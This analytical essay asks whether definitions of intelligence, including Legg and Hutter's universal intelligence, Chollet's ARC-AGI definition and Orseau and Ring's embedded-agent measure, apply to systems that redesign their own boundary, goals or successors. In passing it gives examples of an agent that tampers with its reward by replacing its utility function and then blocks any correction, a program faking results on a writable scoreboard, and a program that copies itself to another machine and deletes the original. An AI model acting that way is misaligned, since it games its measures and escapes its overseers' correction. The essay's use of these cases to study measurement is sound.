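# Do definitions of intelligence still apply to a system that can redesign its own boundary and goals?

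## What the standard definitions of intelligence assume

Researchers in artificial intelligence mostly define a system as intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals in many different situations. This definition is attractive because it covers a person, a dog and a computer program without first settling what thinking is. But to apply it, an evaluator has to know which system they are judging, what surroundings it is in, what its goals are and what counts as achieving them well. This is easy for a chess program or a child sitting an IQ test, but harder for a system that can rewrite its own program, attach new parts to itself, change its goals, or build another system to take over its work.

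The standard wording comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, then both at the Swiss research institute IDSIA. In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected some 70 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and group statements, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. They picked out three recurring features. Intelligence is a property of an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it is related to the agent's ability to succeed at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these into an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

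Legg and Hutter based their one-sentence definition on a reading of the others, not a statistical analysis, and they concede that no definition is objectively correct. Their definition treats the agent, its environments and its goals as fixed, which leaves out two ideas from their collection. The *Encyclopedia Britannica* entry counts "making a change in oneself" as one way of adapting, alongside changing the environment or finding a new one. The AI researcher H. Nakashima holds that a system acquires its criteria for proper behaviour as it goes, so nobody can write them down beforehand. There is a separate literature on definitions that start without a fixed goal.

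### The agent, the environment and the goal

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, translated that sentence into mathematics more or less noun by noun. They start from a loop in which the environment sends the agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The record of all perceptions and actions so far is the *history*.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history, or a probability for each action if the agent behaves partly at random. This framework defines the agent entirely by its policy, so how the agent computes the rule makes no difference. Legg and Hutter would accept a human pressing keys or an enormous table of stored answers. The environment is also a rule, which gives the probability of each next perception, given the history.

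Their example is a game in which someone tosses two coins and the player guesses, before the coins settle, whether there will be 0, 1 or 2 heads. The player earns a dollar for a correct guess and nothing for a wrong one. The player is the agent, and whatever tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess "1" every time, which wins half the rounds.

The agent also needs a goal. Legg and Hutter borrow the method of animal trainers and add to every perception a number called the *reward*, which indicates how good the agent's present situation is. They don't build the goal into the agent because each agent would then have only one, and explaining the goal in words wouldn't work for a dog or for most programs. The agent's goal is fixed in the narrow sense that it always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but whoever writes the environment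 decides what earns reward, and so can set any goal in the broader sense. Legg and Hutter note that a low result may therefore mean either that the agent couldn't do the task or that it never worked out what the task was.

Reward is a special case of a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each history and so states how much better one course of events is than another. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats the reward-driven agent as one whose utility for a history equals the last reward received. Utility functions also allow goals that refer to the agent's own actions, which helps when an agent might find ways to tamper with the reward signal.

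### From reward to a score

An agent's success in one environment is the total reward it can expect there, but this measure requires a decision about how to weigh earlier reward against later reward. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 rounds the second is ahead, by roughly 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much one cares about the near future, and the agents' behaviour doesn't determine that. Legg and Hutter therefore allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so that each environment carries its own weighting of sooner against later.

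To get from one environment to "a wide range" of them, they take every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and add up the agent's results, giving simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy and μ runs over the environments. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ (its Kolmogorov complexity). Each extra bit halves the environment's weight. Υ is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

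Suppose there are only two environments, with K = 3 and K = 5, whose weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that scores 0.8 in the first and 0 in the second gets 0.8/8 = 0.100. An agent that scores 0.4 in the first and 0.8 in the second gets 0.4/8 + 0.8/32 = 0.075. The second agent has the higher unweighted average (0.6 against 0.4) but a lower weighted total, because its higher score is in the environment with less weight.

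The weighting is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations, a preference Legg and Hutter regard as a large part of intelligence. It produces sensible rankings in some easy cases. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does extremely well in one fairly complex environment but fails nearly everywhere else, so it ranks below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's, ranks highest because it always picks the action with the highest expected reward over all the environments still compatible with its history.

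Legg and Hutter raise two well-known problems with the formula. First, K is not computable, so any practical test can only approximate Υ. Second, the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in, which they call the choice of *reference machine*. If changing the machine swapped the two program lengths in the example above, the first agent's score would drop to 0.025 and the second's would rise to 0.1125, reversing their ranking. Legg and Hutter expect such effects to be minor for highly capable agents and simple reference machines, but they admit they have no elegant way to single out the right machine, so whoever computes the score has to choose one.

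### Chollet's definition

François Chollet proposed the main rival definition in 2019, in opposition to the idea that a system's intelligence is how well it performs. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, has adopted his definition. He defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills, "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". He objects that, with enough built-in knowledge or training data, a system can become very good at a task while being poor at anything its makers did not foresee. A fair measure therefore has to account for what the system already knew and how much practice it needed.

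Legg and Hutter agree with Chollet more than this contrast suggests. They also think that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence shows in adapting quickly. They disagree about whether a definition should account for what a system needs in order to perform well. Legg and Hutter think it unnecessary or wrong to include limits on computing resources in the definition. They argue that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it smarter than a human because its brain was smaller. That seems right about brain size, but it is less clear that it answers Chollet's point, which is mainly about knowledge and practice. A giant table of stored answers would score very well on Υ, and Chollet wants to score that kind of system lower.

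For a system that redesigns itself, though, the rival definition requires just as much to stay fixed. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), for example, describes the current test of this kind, a set of small turn-based games on a coloured grid. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and how to win. The score for each level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the number the player took, squared. If five people finished the level, the baseline comes from the third-best of them. A system that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets (10/100)² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more than early ones, and the final score is the average over all games.

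The player has to find the goal but doesn't choose it, although the foundation lists "goal-setting" among the abilities the test measures. A designer wrote the winning condition into each game, and a player that pursued something else on the grid would score zero. This fits the assessment in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, that Chollet's definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals. A system can be very efficient at acquiring skills even if someone else chooses them.

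The test also defines what the system is. Moves in the game count as actions, while reasoning steps and tool calls inside the model do not. At the test's release, the official leaderboard also excluded any *harness*, meaning software that outsiders wrap around a model to guide it. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built while looking at other games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The foundation concludes that we can learn little about general intelligence from harnesses of this kind, and it may be right. But the model alone and the model with its harness are two different agents with different scores, and someone had to decide which one the test would measure.

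Both approaches, then, rest on four fixed parts.

| Fixed part | Who fixes it in universal intelligence | Who fixes it in ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The observer, who names one policy | The foundation: at release, whatever answers through the model's general-purpose interface, with no added harness |
| Environment | Legg and Hutter: every computable environment with bounded total reward | The foundation's game studio, which built 135 games |
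| Goal | Whoever writes the environment, by deciding what earns reward | The game's designer, through a winning condition that the player must discover |
| Success criterion | Legg and Hutter (expected reward, weighted by simplicity), plus whoever picks the reference machine | The foundation: actions compared with a human baseline |

The system under test fixes none of them.

### Learning and self-modification

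Both definitions are designed to give credit for learning, so they already allow for a program that behaves differently on Friday from how it behaved on Monday.

A policy gives an action for every *history*, and Friday's history is longer than Monday's, so the same policy can give different actions on the two days. If the two coins in the earlier example are biased, each landing heads nine times in ten, a player who counts results and guesses the most frequent one may begin with "1" but will soon be guessing "2" and winning about 81% of the rounds. The player's guesses change, but the rule for choosing them stays the same from the first toss to the last. Everitt and colleagues make the same observation about Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates how much reward each action brings in each situation and updates the estimates as rewards arrive. The program follows a single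 policy throughout, even as its preferences change.

*Self-modification* is a change that an agent makes to its own policy, utility function or hardware. In the formal model of Everitt and colleagues, every action consists of a move in the world and a choice of the policy that will pick the next move. An agent that always chooses its present policy is an ordinary agent; if it chooses another, that policy takes over. They also describe a version in which the agent chooses a new utility function, so that later actions serve a different goal. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and receives reward for legal moves and for winning. By typing a certain command instead of a move, the agent can exploit a bug to replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. Its only remaining task is then to prevent anyone from changing the function back.

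The line between learning and self-modification is not quite as firm as this suggests. If a system is deterministic and rewrites itself only through its own actions, its first policy determines which policy comes second for each possible history, the second determines the third, and so on. An observer can combine the whole chain into one policy that maps histories to moves, and score it with Legg and Hutter's formula like any other policy. So rewriting its own program does not by itself put a system beyond the definition. But the score covers the entire chain from the first move, so it is little help in judging whether the version running today is smarter than last week's, or whether it is still trying to do the same thing. The policies also cannot be combined this way if the environment can rewrite the agent, because the agent's next move then no longer depends on the history alone.

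Three kinds of redesign challenge the assumption that these parts are fixed, and a single act can involve all three. A system can move its *boundary*, the line between the agent and its environment. A robot that fits itself with a new arm does this, and perhaps so does a program that starts keeping its memory on somebody else's computer. A system can also change its *goal*, as the chess player did. Or it can produce a *successor*, which is a later version of itself or a new agent to which it hands over its task. Everitt and colleagues cite the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will raise its expected utility.

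### Two ways for a definition to fail

When a redesign does cause trouble, the trouble takes one of two forms, which call for different repairs.

In the first, the definition yields no determinate score because some term in it has no settled value. Legg and Hutter find this fault in a test by W. D. Smith, who left researchers to invent problems and add them to a common pool. No agent has a score until someone specifies which problems are in the pool. A moving boundary can have the same effect. If nobody has said whether the memory on the other computer belongs to the agent, there are two candidate policies and no fact about which one to put into the formula.

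(That K is uncomputable is a different and milder complaint. Once the reference machine is settled, Υ has a definite value which nobody can calculate exactly. Legg and Hutter compare it with the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, and mathematicians use the definition anyway.)

The second form is more misleading because the definition still produces a number, but that number no longer measures intelligence. Legg and Hutter give an example from animal testing. If success were measured by number of offspring, bacteria might rank as the most intelligent life on earth, even though the calculation would be correct. The chess player after its typed command is a similar case. It will always get the highest possible score under its new utility function, but that score doesn't measure its abilities.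 The old chess reward is also a poor measure, because the player may never win another game now that it has stopped trying to.

Legg and Hutter write that the framework "would become meaningless" if the agent had complete control over its rewards, because the perfect agent could simply give itself the maximum reward all the time. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) had already described the remedy, a separate goal system that belongs to neither the agent nor the environment and that gives rewards based on the state of the world. In both papers, they treat this goal system as part of the environment to keep the mathematics simple. Either arrangement works as long as the agent cannot control the part that gives the rewards, and whether it can depends on where the boundary between the agent and its environment lies.

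## Drawing the line between agent and environment

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't determine where the agent ends and its environment begins, because both are rules that turn a history into the next signal. As Abel, Bowling and colleagues point out in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), swapping the words "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. An evaluator therefore needs another way to draw the boundary. Researchers have suggested several, and each commits the evaluator to something different.

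### A cut in a computation

The simplest method is to treat the agent and environment as one chain of computation and cut it at some point. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen. Programmers usually shrink the image before passing it to the neural network. The shrinking step can count as part of the agent, which then receives the full screen, or as part of the environment, which then supplies only small images, and the program makes the same moves in both cases.

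But much of what theorists calculate about the program depends on where the boundary is drawn. In Jiang's smallest example, two situations, A and B, occur equally often. The only available action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell the situations apart and predicts 0.5 for both. If the step that blurs them together belongs to the environment, there is only one situation, with an average reward of 0.5, and the prediction is right. If that step belongs to the agent, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong in both. A standard type of theorem then guarantees the learner a reward of at least 0.5 if the step belongs to the environment, but only −0.5 if it belongs to the agent, which is uninformative because the reward can't be negative.

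According to Jiang, the best possible policy and score also depend on where the line is drawn. In his extreme case, the agent's input includes the state of the game's random number generator, so the best possible player knows every chance event in advance. An evaluator who reports scores as a percentage of the best possible score can therefore make a system look worse just by moving the line.

As long as the policy stays the same, its expected total reward from the start of a task doesn't depend on where the line is drawn, because an observer can estimate it by running the system many times and averaging the total rewards. This helps Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up expected rewards without comparing them with an optimum. But Jiang's result covers a single task, whereas universal intelligence covers every computable environment. To put an agent into another environment, the evaluator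 has to know which parts move with it. The image shrinker, for example, goes with the agent to the next game only if it counts as part of the agent.

### Causal tests

Jiang's boundary between agent and environment can be drawn anywhere. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose an experimental test in *Discovering Agents* that rules out some of these boundaries. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects and it had a chance to learn about the change.

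In the main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time. If the experimenters lower the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, going right gets it only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows this will go left. The experimenters can conclude that the mouse's move is a decision and that the mouse is after the cheese. A rock blocking a pipe fails the test because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

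Whether something counts as an agent depends on how much of the system the evaluator includes. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will work as before, so it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the process of training a program as an agent, but generally not the trained program once its policy has stopped changing.

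Where the line falls also depends on how detailed the model is. One common learning design has an "actor" that picks actions and a "critic" that predicts how well they will turn out. The method finds two agents with different goals if the model includes the variables for both, but only one agent if it has fewer variables. Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate and acknowledge that what counts as a decision is relative to the choice of variables. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that this dependence can be arbitrary. In an example with the same structure as the mouse's, the method finds an agent only if the model has extra variables for the rules connecting its parts, although the models with and without those variables are essentially the same.

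### Markov blankets

A third approach draws the boundary statistically. A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that separates a system from its surroundings, so that someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. For a cell, the blanket would be roughly the membrane. Markov blankets are central to the free energy principle, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of how living things and other systems persist.

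Philosophers disagree about whether a Markov blanket is a fact about the world or part of someone's model. Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues call blankets in the world "Friston blankets" and blankets in a model "Pearl blankets", and accuse the literature of conflating them. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about real boundaries from blankets in a model. *The empire strikes back* (2021), a reply defending Friston's approach, argues that both are the same construct in different mathematical settings.

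An evaluator who only wants to locate an agent faces more practical problems, and *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) lists the main ones. Many interesting systems seem to have several blankets at once, and the method seems not to fit things whose boundaries move, such as flames and organisms. The paper attributes these problems to earlier researchers' focus on static blankets and proposes a way to find moving ones. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites proofs that the probability of finding a blanket approaches 1 as the number of variables in a system grows, if the blanket is allowed to leak slightly.

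That may save the theory, but it makes blankets less useful for drawing a boundary. If nearly every large system has them, then finding one around a program and its notes doesn't show that the notes belong to the agent, because there could easily be another around the program alone.

### The extended mind

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind if they play the right role in the person's thinking. Their best-known case is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook and looks it up later. An evaluator who accepts this argument has to let Otto use his notebook in a memory test.

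The argument needs some limit, or Otto's mind would include every library he could walk to. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) summarises conditions that later philosophers have suggested. An external memory has to help its owner make decisions, its contents have to be able to change, and some process has to select what is relevant. These conditions exclude a library that Otto never visits, but they are still broad. Matthew Sims and Julian Kiverstein argue that the trail a slime mould leaves behind meets them.

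### Is agency relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They start from a standard definition, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Each of these conditions requires a choice:

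- **The boundary.** Niels Bohr's example is a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may or may not count as part of them.
- **The causal variables.** These determine whether the system is the source of its actions, as Kenton and colleagues found.
- **A principle for recognising meaningful goals.** Without one, a rock rolling downhill could have the goal of rolling downhill.
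- **The changes that count as adapting.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts. It is not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. They concede that their argument is purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame, no proof and no rule for choosing between frames.

The four parts of the argument aren't equally strong. Jiang's mathematics supports the claim about boundaries, although one could reply that a different boundary defines a different agent. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone. The claim about goals is weaker. The argument for it shows that evaluators need some principle to exclude silly goals, but not that all such principles are equally good. There is some reason to prefer a principle that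 helps people predict what a system will do.

A measure of intelligence can be relative to where the evaluator draws the agent's boundary without being arbitrary, just as velocity is relative to a frame of reference. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a velocity of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Both values are definite once the frame is stated. Similarly, once an evaluator has said that they are judging Otto with his notebook, his score is as definite as anyone else's.

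But the comparison with velocity makes the problem look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, physicists can convert a velocity from one frame to another, in this case by adding 100. Nobody has a rule that converts Otto's score without the notebook into his score with it, so the evaluator has to run the test again. Second, the passenger can't change the frame by walking, but a system that redesigns itself can change what lies inside its boundary. The evaluator therefore needs to state the boundary at the start and also have a policy for what to do when the system moves it.

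### When the system moves the line

Suppose a program works in a room with two doors. In each round, a lamp shows red or green at random and then goes out. The reward is behind the left door if the lamp was red and behind the right door if it was green. The program has no memory, and when it chooses, it sees only a bare wall. It always picks the left door, so it is correct 50% of the time.

Then the program rewrites itself to make a chalk mark on the wall when the lamp is green, and to pick the right door when it sees a mark. A cleaner wipes the wall after each round. The program is now always correct.

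The extra 50 percentage points require both the new program and a wall that holds chalk. Without such a wall, the new program scores 50%, and the old program scores 50% with any wall. No experiment can therefore divide the gain between the program and the wall. An evaluator could credit each with 25 points, but that split would be a convention. The cause of the improvement is easier to identify, because the wall was there all along and only the program changed. The rewrite caused the improvement, even though the new program needed the wall.

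In this room, the score is 100% whether or not the wall counts as part of the agent. But suppose the evaluator also tests the agent in a second room, where the walls don't take chalk, and gives both rooms equal weight. If the agent is only the program, it scores 100% in the first room and 50% in the second, an average of 75%. If the agent includes the wall, it brings the wall to the second room and scores 100% in both.

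The evaluator can keep the first boundary, redraw it at every step, or score everything together from the start.

| Policy | What counts as the agent | Average before the rewrite | Average after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first boundary | The program | 50% | 75% |
| Redraw at every step | The program, then the program and its wall | 50% | 100% |
| Score the whole | The program and its wall throughout | 50% | 100% |

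Keeping the original boundary makes versions easy to compare, because the evaluator always scores the same part of the world. This approach fails when the system moves its main activity outside that boundary. If the program copies itself to another computer and deletes the original, the evaluator has nothing left to score inside the boundary, however well the copy performs.

**Redrawing the boundary at every step** reflects changes in the system but mixes gains from a new rule with gains from a new boundary. In the example, the new rule accounts for 25 of the 50 points (from 50% to 75% with the old boundary), and the new boundary accounts for the other 25. The evaluator also needs a rule for when the system has absorbed something, and a generous rule is easy to exploit. If a program phoned an expert for every answer, the expert could be counted as part of the program. If a program absorbed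 the source of its rewards, it could give itself any score, a case that Legg and Hutter exclude.

**Scoring the whole** avoids the question of what the system has absorbed, because nothing crosses the boundary. But the evaluator has to list in advance everything the system might take over. The longer the list, the less remains outside to serve as an environment, and Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring say that the boundary may disappear altogether.

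Copies make the line between agent and environment harder to draw than walls do. Legg and Hutter's agent takes one action at a time, so an evaluator who counts ten copies as one agent has to say how ten simultaneous actions combine into one. Kenton and colleagues' method would merge copies that share a goal, but it also merges a human and a robot assistant that share a goal, which they regard as a mistake and hope to correct.

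In most cases, the best compromise is probably to use the original boundary for the main score and report a second score whenever the system has changed its boundary. For the program with the chalk, that means reporting 50%, 75% and 100%, so that readers can see how much of the gain came from better choices and how much from counting more things as part of the agent.

### Experiments with visible paths

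Martin and colleagues tested whether simulated agents can use their surroundings in place of memory. They define an *artifact* as an observation which guarantees that another observation came earlier. For example, a folded page corner shows a reader that they have seen that page unfolded. They prove that if a history contains an artifact, an agent can drop the earlier observation from its record without losing any information about what it will observe next. By their definition, an agent *externalises memory* if it needs less internal capacity to do equally well when artifacts are visible.

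In their experiments, an agent has to find a hidden goal on a grid of 13 by 13 cells. It gets 1 point each time it reaches the goal and then returns to the start. It sees only noisy black-and-white images of the cells around it, and in some runs these images also show a path. Martin and colleagues varied the agent's capacity, meaning the number of weights that it can adjust for each action, and ran each version 30 times. These are the average total rewards for their simpler type of agent:

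| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path to the goal | Fading path made by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

An agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path did about as well as an agent with 400 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues also found some reduction in the agent size needed with neural networks and with less helpful artifacts, such as random paths and geometric landmarks. None of the agents got a reward for following a path.

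Calling the shortest path the agent's memory is a stretch, though. The experimenters drew it, and it contains information the agent never had, so it is more like a signpost. The fading path is a better test because the agent makes it by walking around, much as the program makes its chalk marks, but its effect is far smaller. Martin and colleagues count it as externalised memory at 256 weights because agents with that many weights and the fading path outperformed agents with 400 weights and no path, by 7,599 to 6,434. But the agents without a path happened to do worse with 400 weights than with 256. The lead over the 256-weight agents without a path is only about 1.4 standard errors, which could be chance.

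The simpler agents have fewer weights and also see a smaller part of the image, so the experiment varies field of view along with capacity.

Still, the method is useful for describing where a gain came from. Martin and colleagues keep the boundary fixed and express the environment's contribution as the internal capacity it replaces. In one comparison, an agent with 16 weights and the shortest path did better than an agent with 64 weights and no path, so they put the externalised memory at no more than 48 weights per action. Evaluators can compare this figure across systems, although it doesn't separate the agent's share of the gain from the path's.

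### One model, two scores

A much larger case came up in September 2026, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same set of grid games, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

The two harnesses differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model choose what notes to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes the Standard harness as neutral between providers and the Provider Adapter as specific to OpenAI.

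The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning effort.

With the Standard harness, Astra can use only what it has written down, much like the program with the chalk. Jiang's result about expected reward covers an evaluator who redraws the boundary between agent and environment without changing how the system behaves. It doesn't apply here because the two harnesses pass different information to the model, which then plays differently, so the scores belong to two different policies.

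OpenAI had already argued for the more generous setup in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored higher when it retained its reasoning and its conversations were condensed. Sol had scored 7.8% with the official harness, which discards the model's reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that benchmarks always measure a model together with its technical setup. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair.

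OpenAI is right that there is no score for the model alone, since something has to determine what it receives at each move. ARC Prize is right that comparing models requires the same setup for all of them. The 99.9% score is relevant to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do through OpenAI's own interface, while someone comparing it with a rival needs the 62.7%. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage mistakenly mixed the two setups by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% without it. With the Standard harness, Astra still scores about eight times as high as Sol, 62.7% to 7.8%.

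People built the adapter, so the extra 37 points don't show that Astra can improve itself. If a model wrote such an adapter on its own, the improvement would be the model's work in the same sense that the chalk marks were the program's, and the difference between the two scores would measure how much the model gained by redesigning itself.

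## Scoring an agent that its environment can rewrite

The chalk marks and the harness changed what a program could see, but not the program itself. On a real computer, the program is a string of bits in memory, and a technician, an intruder or a burst of radiation can alter those bits while it runs. The program may then act differently after the same history. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't allow for this, because it scores one policy that applies from the first step to the last.

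An *embedded agent* is part of its environment, which can read, change or destroy it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) proposes what it describes as the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. It starts from the standard measure and moves the agent into the environment piece by piece, first its program and memory, then the computer that runs it.

### Moving the agent into the world

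Universal intelligence sets no limit on how much an agent may compute. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, the agent with the highest score, would compute forever on a real machine and never act.

Stuart Russell's *bounded optimality*, from 1995, adds the missing limit by having the evaluator name a particular computer and consider only the programs that run on it. At each step the program gets a fixed amount of time, say 0.01 seconds. If it hasn't chosen an action by then, the computer takes a default action and the program keeps computing in the next step. A program that needs 0.03 seconds to find an excellent move therefore leaves the computer taking the default action in two steps out of three, and a cruder program that finds a decent move in 0.01 seconds may do better. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest average utility over a stated set of environments, each with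 a stated probability.

Orseau and Ring combine the two definitions and let the program rewrite itself. At each step it outputs an action and the program that will run at the next step, within limits on time and memory. It receives only the latest observation, so it can remember something only by writing it into its next version. The player who counts coin tosses, written as such a program, would output "guess 2" together with a copy of itself in which the count had gone up from 6 to 7. Updating a count and replacing the whole program are now the same operation, which makes the line between learning and self-modification even harder to draw.

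In the next version, which Orseau and Ring call *space-embedded*, the program only proposes its successor, and the environment determines which program runs. If the coin counter proposes a copy with a count of 7, that copy may run unchanged, a memory fault may turn the 7 into 70, or a technician may install a better counting routine. The agent no longer needs separate channels for actions and observations, because the environment can read and write its memory directly. A space-embedded agent can also predict that people will give it new sensors or faster code, which Orseau and Ring say AIXI cannot do even in principle.

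But an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program. In the final, *space-time-embedded* version, the environment also runs the program. The definition then needs no time limit, because the environment determines how much computing the program gets. The only remaining limit is on the length of the first program, which Orseau and Ring interpret as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. Later versions of the program can be longer.

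### The equation

The value of everything that has happened to the agent's memory before step t is:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ × u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

πₜ is the content of the agent's memory at step t, and the sum is over all its possible values. ρ is the probability that the world produces that content, given what came before. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of step t, where the weights add up to 1. The evaluator takes each possible next state of the memory, adds its weighted utility to the value of everything that follows, and averages the results by probability. The most intelligent agent is the initial program π₁ that has the highest V(π₁) among all those within the length limit.

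The equation has no separate symbols for actions and observations, and the only choice is the first program. Everything later follows from ρ, including any changes that the program makes to itself. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, Orseau describes the task as finding the best initial bits for a block of memory somewhere in the world. An evaluator no longer has to decide whether the agent caused a rewrite, but the first program's score then depends on whatever happens next. For example, a mediocre program scores well if it happens to attract a brilliant engineer who replaces it.

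The utility function u stays outside the agent, and the best program may contain a copy of u or no trace of it. The evaluator goes on using the original u, so the chess player that replaced its own utility function scores badly if it stops winning games. But if u is calculated from a scoreboard that the program can write to, the program can still fake its results.

Orseau and Ring accept that the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two start to interact. After that, πₜ is better understood as the part of the world that u evaluates. This part can be the entire world, even if the first program is only a few thousand bits long. If it includes two computers, the evaluator can still score a program that has moved from one to the other. The evaluator therefore has to specify which part of the world to look at and what would count as success there, but not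 what the agent is at step 500.

### A heart in a grid

Orseau and Ring illustrate the measure with a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of live or dead cells. Fixed rules determine each cell's next state from the states of its neighbours. The agent starts as a square of cells, perhaps 100 by 100, which corresponds to a length limit of 10,000 bits. Some pattern inside the square is its "heart". Utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise.

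The surrounding cells can start in any state, and some may send out gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid and can destroy the heart. The best first program is the one whose heart has the longest expected survival time. If gliders are common, the agent may need to detect them, learn where they come from and move out of the way.

Suppose there are only two kinds of world. In a quiet world no gliders arrive, and in a hostile world many do. One agent is a fixed pattern that never changes. It scores 1.0 in a quiet world and 0.1 in a hostile one. The other repairs itself, and scores 0.8 in a hostile world but only 0.9 in a quiet one, because its repairs occasionally damage a healthy heart. (These numbers are invented for the example.)

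If quiet worlds have a total probability of 70%, the fixed agent scores 0.7 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 and the self-repairing agent scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.87.

| Probability of a quiet world | Fixed agent | Self-repairing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 87.5% | 0.8875 | 0.8875 |
| 95% | 0.955 | 0.895 |

The ranking flips at 87.5%. Above that, the measure ranks a pattern that does nothing above one that can repair itself.

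### Problems with the measure

To use the measure, the evaluator needs ρ, a model of the world in which the agent will actually run. If one evaluator thinks that 80% of worlds are quiet, the self-repairing agent scores 0.88 and the fixed agent 0.82. If another thinks that 90% are quiet, the fixed agent scores 0.91 and the self-repairing agent 0.89. Both evaluators have applied the definition correctly. Orseau and Ring admit that we "greatly lack insight into" ρ. The disagreement is partly about facts, which the evaluators could check by counting gliders. No observation could settle which reference machine to use in Legg and Hutter's formula.

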